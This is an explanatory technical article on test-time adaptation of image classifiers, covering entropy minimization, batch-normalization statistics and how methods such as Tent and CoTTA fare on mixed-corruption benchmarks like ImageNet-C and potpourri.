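# Test-time adaptation under mixed distribution shifts

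## What test-time adaptation changes in an image classifier

Test-time adaptation changes a trained model after deployment, using only unlabeled test inputs. Its main use in image classification is on degraded images. A classifier trained on clear photographs loses much of its accuracy on noisy, blurred or foggy ones, and test-time adaptation recovers some of it by adjusting a small set of the network's parameters.

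Take a server that classifies photographs from several hundred roadside cameras. One camera stands in fog, another has frost on its lens, and a third returns grainy pictures at dusk. The classifier's training images were clear daylight photographs, and nobody labels the ones that now come in. The classifier as it left training is the source model, and the mismatch between the training images and the incoming ones is a distribution shift. The kind at issue here is covariate shift, which Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, define by two conditions on an image $x$ and its class $y$:

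$$p_s(x) \neq p_t(x), \qquad p_s(y \mid x) = p_t(y \mid x)$$

The subscript $s$ stands for the source (training) distribution and $t$ for the target (test) distribution. Foggy pictures differ from clear ones, but the correct label for any given picture stays the same. In *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from label shift, where the proportions of the classes change. For example, a diagnostic model trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients undergoes label shift when it is used in a region where the disease is common.

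One way to adapt a classifier to fog and frost is fine-tuning, which means collecting photographs taken in those conditions, labeling them and training the classifier further. Offline domain adaptation needs no labels for the new images, but it trains on them together with the original labeled training set, and the resulting model stays fixed in use. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) described a stricter setting in which only the trained model and the unlabeled test images are available. It called this fully test-time adaptation to distinguish it from test-time training, an earlier approach that adds an extra task, such as recognizing how far an image has been rotated, to the original training and continues that task during testing. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues noted that a company may distribute a model without its training data for reasons of privacy, profit or bandwidth,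 and that going through the training data again during use may take too much computation.

The adaptation is also online. Some domain adaptation methods do without source data too, but as Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, point out, they work through a whole test set, often several times, which makes them hard to use on requests that need an answer as they arrive. An online method receives a batch of images, returns its predictions, makes a small correction to the model and moves on. Maharana and colleagues write the correction at step $t$ as

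$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^{t} - \alpha \nabla_{\theta} L(x_t; \theta^{t})$$

where $\theta$ is the set of model parameters, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $L$ a loss that uses no labels. A method then has to settle what $L$ measures and which part of $\theta$ may change.

### The corruption benchmarks

Researchers test test-time adaptation methods on artificially degraded copies of standard image collections. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

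| Group | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Most corruption types imitate a fault found in real pictures. Gaussian noise appears in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and zoom blur occurs when a camera moves rapidly toward an object. Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the corruption from image to image where they could, so each picture in the fog set has its own fog. They supplied one extra type for each of the four groups for further experiments, and Schneider and colleagues used these extra types to choose the settings of their method without using the 15 test types.

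Each corruption type comes at five severities, which makes 75 combinations. Each combination, such as fog at severity 5, is called a corruption domain. ImageNet-C has all 50,000 images in every domain, or 250,000 per corruption type. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same types and severities to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, datasets of very small pictures with 10 and 100 classes, so they have 50,000 images per type. In the CIFAR-10-C files that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) released as *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*, the first 10,000 images of each type have severity 1 and the last 10,000 have severity 5. According to Maharana and colleagues, the usual test with one corruption after another uses only 5,000 images from each ImageNet-C domain.

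The corruptions greatly reduce accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured 76.1% accuracy on the clean ImageNet validation images for ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. Schneider and colleagues measured 39.2% for the same architecture across all corruptions and severities. The benchmark images are still simpler than the roadside server's pictures because each has only one synthetic corruption, apart from light JPEG compression of the saved ImageNet-C files. A real camera's picture can have fog, noise and blur at once.

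### What normalization layers compute

The part of the network that Tent changes is its normalization layers. Every layer of a network passes on an array of numbers, its activations. In a convolutional network that processes a batch of $N$ images, the array has $C$ channels, each holding the responses of one learned filter at $H \times W$ positions in each image. A normalization layer centers and rescales these numbers before the next layer uses them. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, give the formula that most such layers share:

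$$y = \gamma \, \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the normalization statistics, the mean and variance that the layer computes from activations, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the denominator away from zero. The affine parameters $\gamma$ (scale) and $\beta$ (offset) are weights learned by gradient descent, one pair per channel. Types of normalization differ mainly in the set of activations they use to compute $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$. *Group Normalization* (Wu and He, 2018) defines these sets for convolutional networks as follows.

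| Type | One mean and variance for | Values that enter them | Do other images in the batch matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | each channel | all images and all positions | yes |
| Group normalization | each image and group of channels | all positions and all channels of the group | no |
| Layer normalization | each image | all positions and all channels | no |

Group normalization with a single group is the same as layer normalization; Wu and He use 32 groups by default. Transformers cut an image into patches and represent each patch by a vector called a token. Their layer normalization computes a separate mean and variance for each token, over that token's channels only. *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) proposes the name TokenNorm for this variant, because convolutional networks sometimes apply layer normalization differently. Neither variant uses other images in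 the calculation. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) stresses that the layer performs the same computation in training and in use, and that it works on a batch of one.

In batch normalization, an image's normalized activations depend on the other images in the batch. For example, if three images have activations of 1, 3 and 5 in some channel at a single position, their mean is 3, so the second image's normalized value is 0. If an image with an activation of 11 replaces the third one, the mean rises to 5 and the standard deviation to 4.32, and the second image's normalized value becomes −0.46.

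In *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015), the output for an image depends on the other images in its batch only during training. After training, the layer uses a fixed mean and variance estimated from the training data, so a source model with batch normalization classifies each of the server's photographs independently of the others. The dependence returns when an adaptation method replaces these stored statistics with new ones computed from each test batch.

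A batch normalization layer's stored statistics describe clear images. Corrupted images produce activations with different means and variances, so the layer no longer centers and scales them correctly. Schneider and colleagues replaced the stored statistics with ones from corrupted images and changed nothing else. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 50.7% when the statistics came from all the images of a corruption domain. It reached 48.6% with only eight images at a time, when the training statistics were blended in to steady the estimate.

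### Entropy as a loss without labels

Changing the affine parameters takes a loss, and without labels the loss has to come from the predictions themselves. For one image, a classifier outputs probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_C$ over its $C$ classes (here $C$ counts classes, not channels). The entropy of the prediction measures how widely the probability spreads:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \ln p_c$$

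Entropy is 0 when one class has a probability of 1, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln C$ for $C$ classes, when all classes are equally likely. With three classes the maximum is 1.099. A confident prediction of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.0948 + 0.1498 + 0.1498 = 0.3944. An uncertain prediction of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 has an entropy of 0.367 + 0.367 + 0.347 = 1.081, close to the maximum.

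Entropy minimization updates the weights to lower the entropy $H$. The network's last step converts a raw score for each class $k$ into a probability $p_k$, and the derivative of $H$ with respect to that score is $-p_k(\ln p_k + H)$. This derivative is most negative for the most probable class, so lowering the entropy raises that class's score most. For the uncertain prediction, the derivatives are −0.066, −0.011 and +0.076, so the step raises the first score, raises the second slightly and lowers the third.

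Entropy is computed without labels, so the confident prediction above has an entropy of 0.394 whether its favored class is right or wrong. The method relies on an observed relationship between entropy and error. On CIFAR-100-C, Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates, and that entropy rose with the severity of the corruption. But across the 75 corruption domains, the change in entropy after adaptation was only weakly correlated with the change in the true classification loss, with a rank correlation of 0.22.

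### One step of Tent

Tent, short for test entropy, combines new normalization statistics with entropy minimization. Before the first batch arrives, it discards the stored statistics of the batch normalization layers and freezes every weight except the affine parameters, which make up less than 1% of the model. Each batch then goes through the same cycle:

1. The images pass forward through the network. Each normalization layer in turn computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the current batch, and the network outputs class probabilities. These are the predictions that the user receives.
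2. Tent computes the entropy of each prediction and averages it over the batch.
3. A backward pass gives the gradient of that average with respect to every $\gamma$ and $\beta$.
4. An optimizer moves the affine parameters a small distance against the gradient, and the next batch passes through the changed model.

In its simplest form the last step is

$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \alpha \frac{\partial H}{\partial \gamma}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta - \alpha \frac{\partial H}{\partial \beta}$$

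These updates need minus signs to minimize entropy, but a diagram in the Tent paper shows them with plus signs. Wang and colleagues used batches of 64 images and a learning rate of 0.00025 on ImageNet, and batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001 on the smaller datasets.

New normalization statistics change the predictions for the batch they are computed from, while new affine parameters affect predictions only from the next batch on, unless the operator runs a second forward pass. The next batch replaces the statistics but starts from the updated affine parameters. A model with group or layer normalization has no stored statistics to replace, so only its affine parameters change.

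Both changes make the prediction for each image depend on other images. The gradient for a scale $\gamma$ is a sum over the images in the batch, where each term is the image's normalized activation multiplied by the derivative of the entropy with respect to the layer's output. All the images therefore contribute to one shared update. Wang and colleagues wanted this sharing because minimizing the entropy of a single prediction has the trivial solution of giving all the probability to the class that is already most probable. Sharing does not always prevent a trivial solution, and an adapted model can still collapse, assigning nearly every image to one or a few classes.

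Wang and colleagues updated only the affine parameters, both to keep adaptation stable and to reduce computation. When they let entropy minimization change all the weights, the adapted model never outperformed the source model. Updating only the last layer helped at first and then made the model worse as optimization continued.

### Gains on single corruptions

The tests that established Tent used batches in which every image had the same corruption. The server's photographs would instead form a mixed stream, because each request comes from a different camera. The table gives mean accuracies over the 15 corruption types at severity 5, with Wang and colleagues' error rates converted to accuracies. The newer row comes from *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026), which repeated the CIFAR-10-C test with a larger network and started from a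 fresh copy of the source model for every corruption domain.

| Dataset and study | Source model | New statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, Wang and colleagues | 59.2% | 82.7% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-100-C, Wang and colleagues | 32.8% | 57.4% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10-C, Guha Majumdar and Saha | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

The 2020 figures come from offline adaptation, in which the model updates on the test images before classifying them. The 2026 figures come from online adaptation. On ImageNet-C, averaged over all severities, Wang and colleagues reached 56.0% accuracy with online adaptation, compared with 50.1% with new statistics alone. The best result they cited from more robust training was 52.6%.

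Most of the gain in the table comes from replacing the statistics, which accounts for 23.5 of Tent's 26.5 points on CIFAR-10-C in 2020 and 23.1 of 24.9 points in 2026. Guha Majumdar and Saha decline to rank Tent above the replacement of statistics because the confidence intervals of the two average gains overlap. But those intervals largely reflect differences among the corruption domains, and Tent had the higher mean at each of the five severities, so its advantage looks real but small. Most of the benefit thus depends on a mean and a variance that describe the whole batch, which is a reasonable summary when every image has the same corruption.

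Adaptation can reduce accuracy even with one corruption at a time. When Wang and colleagues used Tent in 2020 to adapt a model trained on handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. Schneider and colleagues found that new statistics did not help networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and made the largest slightly worse. In the 2026 experiments, Tent raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 points across all 75 domains but did worse than the source model in six: brightness at severities 1 to 3, and fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. The source model already classified at least 90% of the images in those six domains correctly, so there were few errors left to fix.

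## How a mixed test stream is built and scored

Tent's gains on single corruptions were measured in tests that reset the model to the source model before each corruption domain. A mixed stream mixes the same images across domains, and one model adapts to all of them. Researchers also use a sequential stream, an intermediate case in which one model adapts to the domains one after another.

| | One corruption at a time | Sequential stream | Mixed stream |
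|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the images | one corruption domain per run | 15 domains in turn | all 15 domains shuffled together |
| Return to the source model | before every domain | never | never |
| Corruption types in a batch of 64 | 1 | 1 | 14.8 on average |
| Chance that the next image has the same type | 1 | almost 1 | 1 in 15 |
| Batches without a reset, at 50,000 images per domain | 782 | about 11,700 | 11,719 |

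*Online Test-time Adaptation*, Marsden and Döbler's public collection of benchmark code, includes a setting for each protocol. The first resets the model at the end of each corruption, which requires knowing where that corruption ends. Continual test-time adaptation, the common name for adapting to a sequential stream, uses no resets and gives the method no signal when the corruption changes.

According to Maharana and colleagues, the standard sequential stream presents the domains in a fixed order, with abrupt changes between them and the same number of images from each. Each domain contributes all 10,000 of its images in CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, and the usual 5,000 in ImageNet-C. Some studies repeat the whole sequence ten times to see whether a method stays stable.

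### Building the stream

For ImageNet-C, the construction of a mixed stream has five steps:

1. Pool the 15 sets of corrupted images at severity 5, which makes 750,000 images. The class labels and corruption types go into a separate record for scoring.
2. Shuffle the whole pool with a random seed.
3. Cut the shuffled list into batches, usually of 64 images.
4. Pass the batches to the method in order. For each batch the model returns its predictions and the method makes one update, which stays in place for all later batches.
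5. Compare the predictions with the labels and compute the accuracy over the whole stream.

Some experiments use only part of the pool. The code by Marsden and Döbler takes 5,000 images per ImageNet-C domain unless the user asks for all 50,000, so its default mixed stream has 75,000 images in 1,172 batches. *MoETTA* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists 750,000 images per severity, and its accuracies for an unadapted model imply that all of them were used (the calculation comes with its benchmarks below).

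Whether a method works can depend on the length of the stream. Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2024), in *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*, ran eight adaptation methods on sequential ImageNet-C streams with 500, 5,000 and 50,000 images per corruption. With 5,000 images, all eight had lower error than the source model. With 50,000, most collapsed or lost part of their gain. A good result on 75,000 mixed images is therefore weak evidence of how a method will perform on 750,000.

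The full pool also contains each original photograph 15 times, once per corruption type. Successive versions of a photograph are about 47,000 images apart on average, and roughly one batch in 27 contains two versions of the same photograph. This repetition could reinforce mistakes, because entropy minimization favors the class that is already most probable, and by the middle of the stream the model has typically updated on about seven versions of each photograph. It can't reveal the correct answers, because the method never receives labels. A sequential stream has the same repetition, but a run on a single corruption contains each photograph only once.

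Repetition also makes the final score less precise. A photograph with an unusual subject or a doubtful label is likely to cause errors in many of its 15 versions, so the 750,000 predictions provide less independent evidence than predictions on 750,000 different photographs would.

### What a batch of 64 contains

With 15 equally common corruption types, a batch of 64 holds on average 64/15, or about 4.3, images of each. The number varies from batch to batch with a standard deviation of 2.0. For a batch of $B$ images and $K$ types, the expected number of different types is

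$$K\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^{B}\right]$$

Each image has a 14/15 chance of not being foggy, so a batch of 64 has no foggy images with probability $(14/15)^{64}$, or 0.012. Each type is therefore present with probability 0.988, and a batch contains 15 × 0.988 = 14.8 types on average. About 83% of batches contain all 15. This calculation assumes the images are drawn independently, which makes no visible difference with a pool this large. Smaller batches contain fewer types, with an average of 6.4 in a batch of eight.

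The classes are mixed as well. A batch of 64 images drawn at random from 1,000 equally common classes contains about 62 different classes, so the four or so foggy images in it almost always show different subjects. Estimating how fog changes the activations from that batch would require separating its effect from that of the subjects.

In a mixed stream, the probability that two consecutive images have the same corruption type is about 1 in 15 (49,999/749,999). In a sequential stream of the same length, only 14 of the 749,999 consecutive pairs differ in type.

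The full mixed stream has 11,719 batches (the last has only 48 images), compared with 782 for a single corruption. A method that updates once per batch therefore makes about 15 times as many updates without a reset, so small errors in each update can build up over more steps.

The benchmark is simpler than the server with its roadside cameras in that the 15 types keep equal shares from the first batch to the last. On a real road network, fog would cover many cameras in the morning and be gone by noon. The server could also record which camera took each picture and keep separate estimates for each camera, whereas the benchmark provides no such identifier.

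### What sequential methods gain from continuity

In a sequential stream, the most recent images are a good sample of the next ones. A method can use this through a running average, which updates an estimate $m$ with each new measurement $x_t$:

$$m_t = (1-\tau)\,m_{t-1} + \tau x_t$$

The rate $\tau$ is small, so the average changes slowly and random differences between batches cancel out. Suppose a channel has a mean activation of 2 on foggy images and 6 on noisy ones. If the foggy images come first, the running average settles near 2, then moves to 6 when the noisy ones start. If the two kinds alternate at random in equal numbers, it settles near 4, which is correct for the mixture but wrong for both kinds. The average then contains almost no information about which corruption the next image has.

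Adapting to one corruption can also help a model on the next if the two are similar. Marsden and colleagues used Tent to adapt a ResNet-50 to one corruption at severity 3 and then tested it on all the others, using learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.001. After adaptation to Gaussian noise, the higher rate gave 2.4 points less error on impulse noise but 5.7 points more on contrast and 4.6 points more on clean images. The usual sequence begins with three kinds of noise, so early updates remain useful for a while but then increase error on later domains.

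This damage is part of what *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation* (Niloy, 2024) calls catastrophic forgetting, the gradual loss of what the model learned from the source data. The paper also describes the danger of error accumulation. Methods that learn from the model's own predictions can turn early mistakes into training targets, which lead to more mistakes.

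CoTTA, the 2022 method that introduced the standard sequential protocol, has a remedy for each. It keeps two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The student changes after every batch by learning to match the teacher's predictions. For difficult images, CoTTA averages these predictions over many altered copies of the image. The teacher's weights $\theta'$ are a running average of the student's weights $\theta$:

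$$\theta' \leftarrow a\,\theta' + (1-a)\,\theta$$

After each update, CoTTA also resets a small random selection of the student's weights to their source values, which limits forgetting. The averaging limits error accumulation. Fan and colleagues set $a$ to 0.999, used 32 altered copies, and gave each weight a 0.001 probability of being reset per update.

With these settings, CoTTA's teacher changes slowly relative to the length of a domain. A domain of 5,000 images takes 79 batches, after which the teacher's weights from the start of the domain still make up 92% of the average. After the 782 batches of a full domain, they make up 46%. The teacher therefore steadies the model more than it follows the current corruption. CoTTA is also slow. Fan and colleagues measured its running time at 8.0 times that of the unadapted model, compared with 2.3 times for Tent.

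Marsden and colleagues ran CoTTA on both kinds of stream at severity 5. Converted from error rates, the accuracies are as follows.

| Dataset and network | Source model | CoTTA, sequential stream | CoTTA, mixed stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, WideResNet-28 | 56.5% | 83.5% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-100-C, ResNeXt-29 | 53.6% | 67.2% | 56.9% |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 18.0% | 36.9% | 24.0% |
| ImageNet-C, Swin-B | 36.0% | 40.7% | 36.7% |
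| ImageNet-C, ViT-B/16 | 39.8% | 23.0% | 10.7% |

When the test stream is mixed, CoTTA's gain over the source model shrinks from 27.0 points to 11.0 on CIFAR-10-C, and from 18.9 to 6.0 with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. Both networks use batch normalization, so part of the loss comes from computing normalization statistics on mixed batches. Swin-B is a transformer with layer normalization, so those statistics cannot explain why its gain falls from 4.7 points to 0.7.

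With ViT-B/16, another transformer, CoTTA did worse than the source model in both streams. But Fan and colleagues used different pretrained weights for the same architecture and searched for a good learning rate, and their CoTTA reached 60.5% on a mixed stream, compared with 55.5% for their source model. The failure seems to depend more on the settings and weights than on the architecture.

Other sequential methods rely on recognizing a change of domain. Maharana and colleagues describe tests with recurring domains, where a method benefits from detecting that an earlier corruption has returned and reusing what it learned the first time. A detector that compares consecutive batches fails on a mixed stream because every batch contains nearly the same mixture. A detector that compares consecutive images would find a change of corruption type at 14 of every 15 steps, which is far too often to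 start a new adaptation each time.

In a sequential stream, resetting the model at the boundary between two corruptions discards changes that suited the old corruption and may hurt performance on the new one. A mixed stream has no such boundaries. The model can still be reset at fixed intervals, as in the method RDumb, which *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu et al.) mentions as a precaution against collapse.

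A milder form of reset moves the weights slightly toward the source model after every update. When Marsden and colleagues added this step to their method, ROID, the mean error fell from 46.1% to 45.0% on sequential streams but rose from 46.4% to 46.9% on mixed streams. Their explanation is that the step protects a model from adapting too closely to one narrow domain, and a mixed stream is already broad.

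Some protocols fall between the sequential and the mixed stream. Maharana and colleagues describe one with gradual transitions, in which the chance of drawing an image from the current domain falls while the chance of drawing one from the next domain rises. Batches near a transition contain both corruptions, but they are a small part of the stream. In another protocol, Continual Dynamic Change, domains return at irregular intervals and vary in duration, and a parameter controls how often they switch. When they switch very often, many batches contain several corruptions and the stream begins to resemble a mixed one.

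### From MixNorm to CrossMix

Hu, Uzunbas and colleagues (2021) introduced shuffled corruptions in *MixNorm*, objecting that existing tests assumed large batches and a single kind of shift. They kept the standard score, an average over 15 separate evaluations, and added one evaluation with all 15 corruption types shuffled together. They also varied the batch size from 1 to 200, whereas the standard protocol fixed it at 200 for CIFAR-10-C and 64 for ImageNet-C. Both changes favored their own method, which estimates normalization statistics for a single image, but the objection holds for any method.

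The mixed stream became widely known through SAR, a more stable form of entropy minimization. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) treated mixed shifts as one of three difficult conditions, along with very small batches and changing class proportions. Their code runs the mixture of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions as a separate type of experiment, though its instructions do not give the number of images. In the paper's first figure, Tent's accuracy with a batch-normalized ResNet-50 is 42.6% on single domains and 2.3% on mixed ones. Fan and colleagues call this mixture the classical setting and the de facto standard.

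In 2024, Marsden and colleagues classified test streams, including mixed ones, by how often the domain changes and by whether neighboring images tend to share a class. They tested ROID on four combinations of these properties. They also mixed domains other than synthetic corruptions, using ImageNet-D109, which covers 109 classes in five styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, photographs and sketches.

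*Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced three further streams to test its normalization method, FIND. In CrossMix, every batch contains images from several of the 15 corruption domains. Shuffle alternates between batches from one domain and batches from several, and in Random the number of domains in each batch is random. In the main tests, all three use severity 5 and batches of 64.

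CrossMix does not fix the share of each corruption. If the shares are equal, it is nearly the same as the classical mixed stream at this batch size, since random shuffling already puts almost every type into every batch. Shuffle and Random are easier because some of their batches have only one corruption. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, Tent reached 28.3% accuracy when every batch had one corruption, 23.8% in Shuffle, 23.2% in Random and 18.5% in CrossMix. The source model had between 25.6% and 25.9% in the three mixed streams, so Tent lowered accuracy in all of them. The source model's predictions do not depend on the order of the images, so its slightly different accuracies suggest that the streams did not contain exactly the same images.

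Jiang and colleagues also built versions of CrossMix with 6, 9 and 12 domains. On CIFAR-10-C, the source model's accuracy rises from 46.6% with 6 domains to 57.4% with 15, which means the smaller mixtures contain harder corruptions on average. The gain over the source model is therefore a fairer way to compare how much mixing hurts across versions than accuracy alone.

### Potpourri and potpourri+

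Fan and colleagues argued that 15 synthetic corruptions are too narrow a range and built two larger mixtures. Potpourri adds three datasets to ImageNet-C. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, embroidery and other renditions, ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings, and ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that accurate classifiers misclassify. Potpourri+ adds the clean ImageNet validation images to test whether a model that adapts to difficult images still recognizes ordinary ones.

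| Part | Images | Classes | Share of potpourri | Share of potpourri+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 750,000 | 1,000 | 89.5% | 84.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 1,000 | 6.1% | 5.7% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet validation images | 50,000 | 1,000 | none | 5.6% |

The shares follow from the sizes of the datasets, on the assumption that every image enters the stream. The results for the unadapted ViT-B/16 support this assumption. Its accuracy is 54.18% on potpourri and 55.92% on potpourri+, and the only difference between the two is the clean images. With totals of 838,389 and 888,389 images, the accuracy on the clean images has to be

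$$\frac{888{,}389 \times 55.92 - 838{,}389 \times 54.18}{50{,}000} \approx 85.1\%$$

which is a plausible value for this network. If ImageNet-C had contributed only 5,000 images per corruption and the other datasets all of theirs, the same calculation would give 61.6%. That is far too low for a model that classifies 55.5% of the most severely corrupted images correctly.

Potpourri is thus still mostly a corruption benchmark. A batch of 64 has about 57 images from ImageNet-C, four sketches and two renditions, and an ImageNet-A image appears in about every second batch. To illustrate how varied the new mixture is, Fan and colleagues plotted the network's internal representations of 7,500 images from each of the four datasets, so the plot weights the datasets equally, unlike the stream. Potpourri+ also contains each ImageNet validation photograph 16 times, once clean and 15 times corrupted.

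### Accuracy on separate and mixed streams

Separate-adaptation accuracy summarizes the protocol with resets. If $A_d$ is the accuracy on corruption domain $d$ for a model that starts from the source weights and adapts to that domain alone, then

$$A_{\text{sep}} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{d=1}^{15} A_d$$

Mixed accuracy is the share of correct predictions over the $N$ images of a mixed stream, where $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted class of image $i$, $y_i$ is its label, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise:

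$$A_{\text{mix}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} [\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

Some papers label separate-adaptation accuracy "avg. adapt" and mixed accuracy "mix adapt", and others report error rates instead. Both are normally measured online, so an image is not scored again after the model has adapted further. Separate-adaptation accuracy therefore includes 15 starts from the unadapted model, compared with one for mixed accuracy.

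A third measure, per-corruption averaging, computes accuracy separately for each of the 15 corruption types in a mixed stream and takes the mean. When all types have the same number of images, as in the classical mixed stream, the result equals mixed accuracy. The 15 separate values still show how accuracy varies by type, since a mixed accuracy of 60% could mean 60% on every type, or 70% on ten types and 40% on the other five.

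In potpourri, averaging over images gives a different score from averaging over datasets, because the datasets have very different sizes. Fan and colleagues average over all images, so a method that gained one point on ImageNet-C and lost five points on each of the other three datasets would still improve its score by 0.4 points.

The difference between separate-adaptation accuracy and mixed accuracy measures how much a method loses under mixing. Fan and colleagues cite MGTTA, a strong earlier method, whose accuracy fell from 71.3% on single domains to 65.9% on the mixture. The source model has no such loss when both tests use the same images, because it classifies each image independently. For an adapting method, mixing puts many corruptions in each batch, removes the resets, and increases the number of updates per start from 782 to 11,719. A sequential stream of the same length helps separate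 these effects. It also has no resets and about as many updates, so comparing it with the mixed stream isolates the effect of the order.

Results also vary with the random order of the stream. Fan and colleagues repeated each test with three seeds, and for Tent with ViT-B/16 the standard deviation was at most 0.08 points. For BECoTTA, which divides images among several small sets of added weights, it reached 20.5 points on potpourri with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. A single run can therefore give a good estimate for a stable method, but for an unstable one the result may mostly reflect the seed.

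## Why batch normalization fails when a batch mixes corruptions

When a method computes its normalization statistics from a batch that mixes about 15 types of corruption, each batch normalization layer uses one mean and one variance per channel for all of them. These statistics describe the mixture as a whole and may not fit any of the individual corruptions. The same calculation works well when the batch contains only one type of corruption.

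### Why new statistics help with one corruption

During training, the later layers learn to work with activations that have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before the affine step. Suppose fog multiplies every activation $x$ in a channel by a positive number $a$ and adds $b$. If the clear pictures had mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the foggy ones have mean $a\mu + b$ and standard deviation $a\sigma$. Normalizing the foggy activations with their own statistics gives

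$$\frac{(ax+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

so the later layers receive exactly what the clear pictures would have given them.

In 2020, Schneider and colleagues stated that replacing the training statistics with statistics from the shifted data removes a covariate shift if the shift changes only the means and variances of the activations. Real corruptions only partly meet this condition, because blur and noise also destroy detail. Even after the replacement, error rates were higher for corruptions whose statistics were further from the training statistics.

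The method also requires that the statistics depend more on the corruption than on what the pictures show. Benz, Zhang and colleagues checked this in one layer of a ResNet-50 in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020). Batches of different photographs had very similar statistics when all were clean or all had Gaussian noise. Clean and noisy batches differed more, even when they showed the same photographs. A small sample is therefore enough. Using statistics from 32 images of each corruption domain raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7%.

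Schneider and colleagues found that without help from the training statistics, about eight images were needed to beat the unadapted network, and that the benefit leveled off at 16 to 32. Their blend for smaller batches is

$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

Here $\mu_s$ is the stored training mean, $\mu_t$ is the mean of the $n$ test images, and $N$ is the number of images the training mean counts for. The variances are combined in the same way. With $N = 16$, even a single test image improved the result.

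Both groups assumed that the corruption stays the same for a while. Benz and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car, which can collect a few images after the weather changes and use them until it changes again. The roadside server has no period in which the corruption stays the same.

### The mean and variance of a mixed batch

Let corruption domain $d$ make up a share $w_d$ of the images, and let its activations in some channel have mean $m_d$ and variance $v_d$. The pooled mean is the weighted mean of the domain means:

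$$\mu = \sum_d w_d\, m_d$$

For the variance, take an activation $x$ from domain $d$ and split its distance from the pooled mean into $(x - m_d) + (m_d - \mu)$. When this sum is squared and averaged over the domain, the cross term vanishes because $x - m_d$ averages to zero. What remains is $v_d + (m_d - \mu)^2$, and averaging over the domains gives

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_d w_d\, v_d + \sum_d w_d\,(m_d - \mu)^2$$

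The pooled variance is the average variance within the domains plus the variance of the domain means. After normalization, the activations of domain $d$ have mean $(m_d - \mu)/\sigma$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{v_d}/\sigma$, but the later layers were trained on activations normalized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Suppose half the images are foggy, with mean 0 in one channel, and half are noisy, with mean 4, and both groups have variance 1. The pooled mean is 2 and the pooled variance is 1 + 4 = 5, so the pooled standard deviation is 2.24. After normalization, the foggy images have mean −0.89 and the noisy ones +0.89, and the standard deviation within each group has shrunk from 1 to 0.45. Four fifths of the variance in the normalized channel comes from the difference between the two corruptions, and one fifth comes from differences between images with the same corruption.

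In a ResNet, most normalization layers feed a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. If the activations are normally distributed and the affine parameters are $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, half of them should pass through the ReLU. With the pooled statistics, 2.3% of the filter's activations pass on foggy images and 97.7% pass on noisy ones.

Updating the affine parameters can't repair this, because both groups share one scale and one offset. Setting $\gamma = 2.24$ and $\beta = 2$ gives the foggy images the correct mean of 0 and spread of 1, but it puts the noisy images back at a mean of 4.

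The error grows as the domain means move further apart relative to the spread within each domain. For two equally common domains, each with variance 1, it grows as follows.

| Distance between the domain means | Pooled variance | Offset of each domain | Remaining spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 17 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

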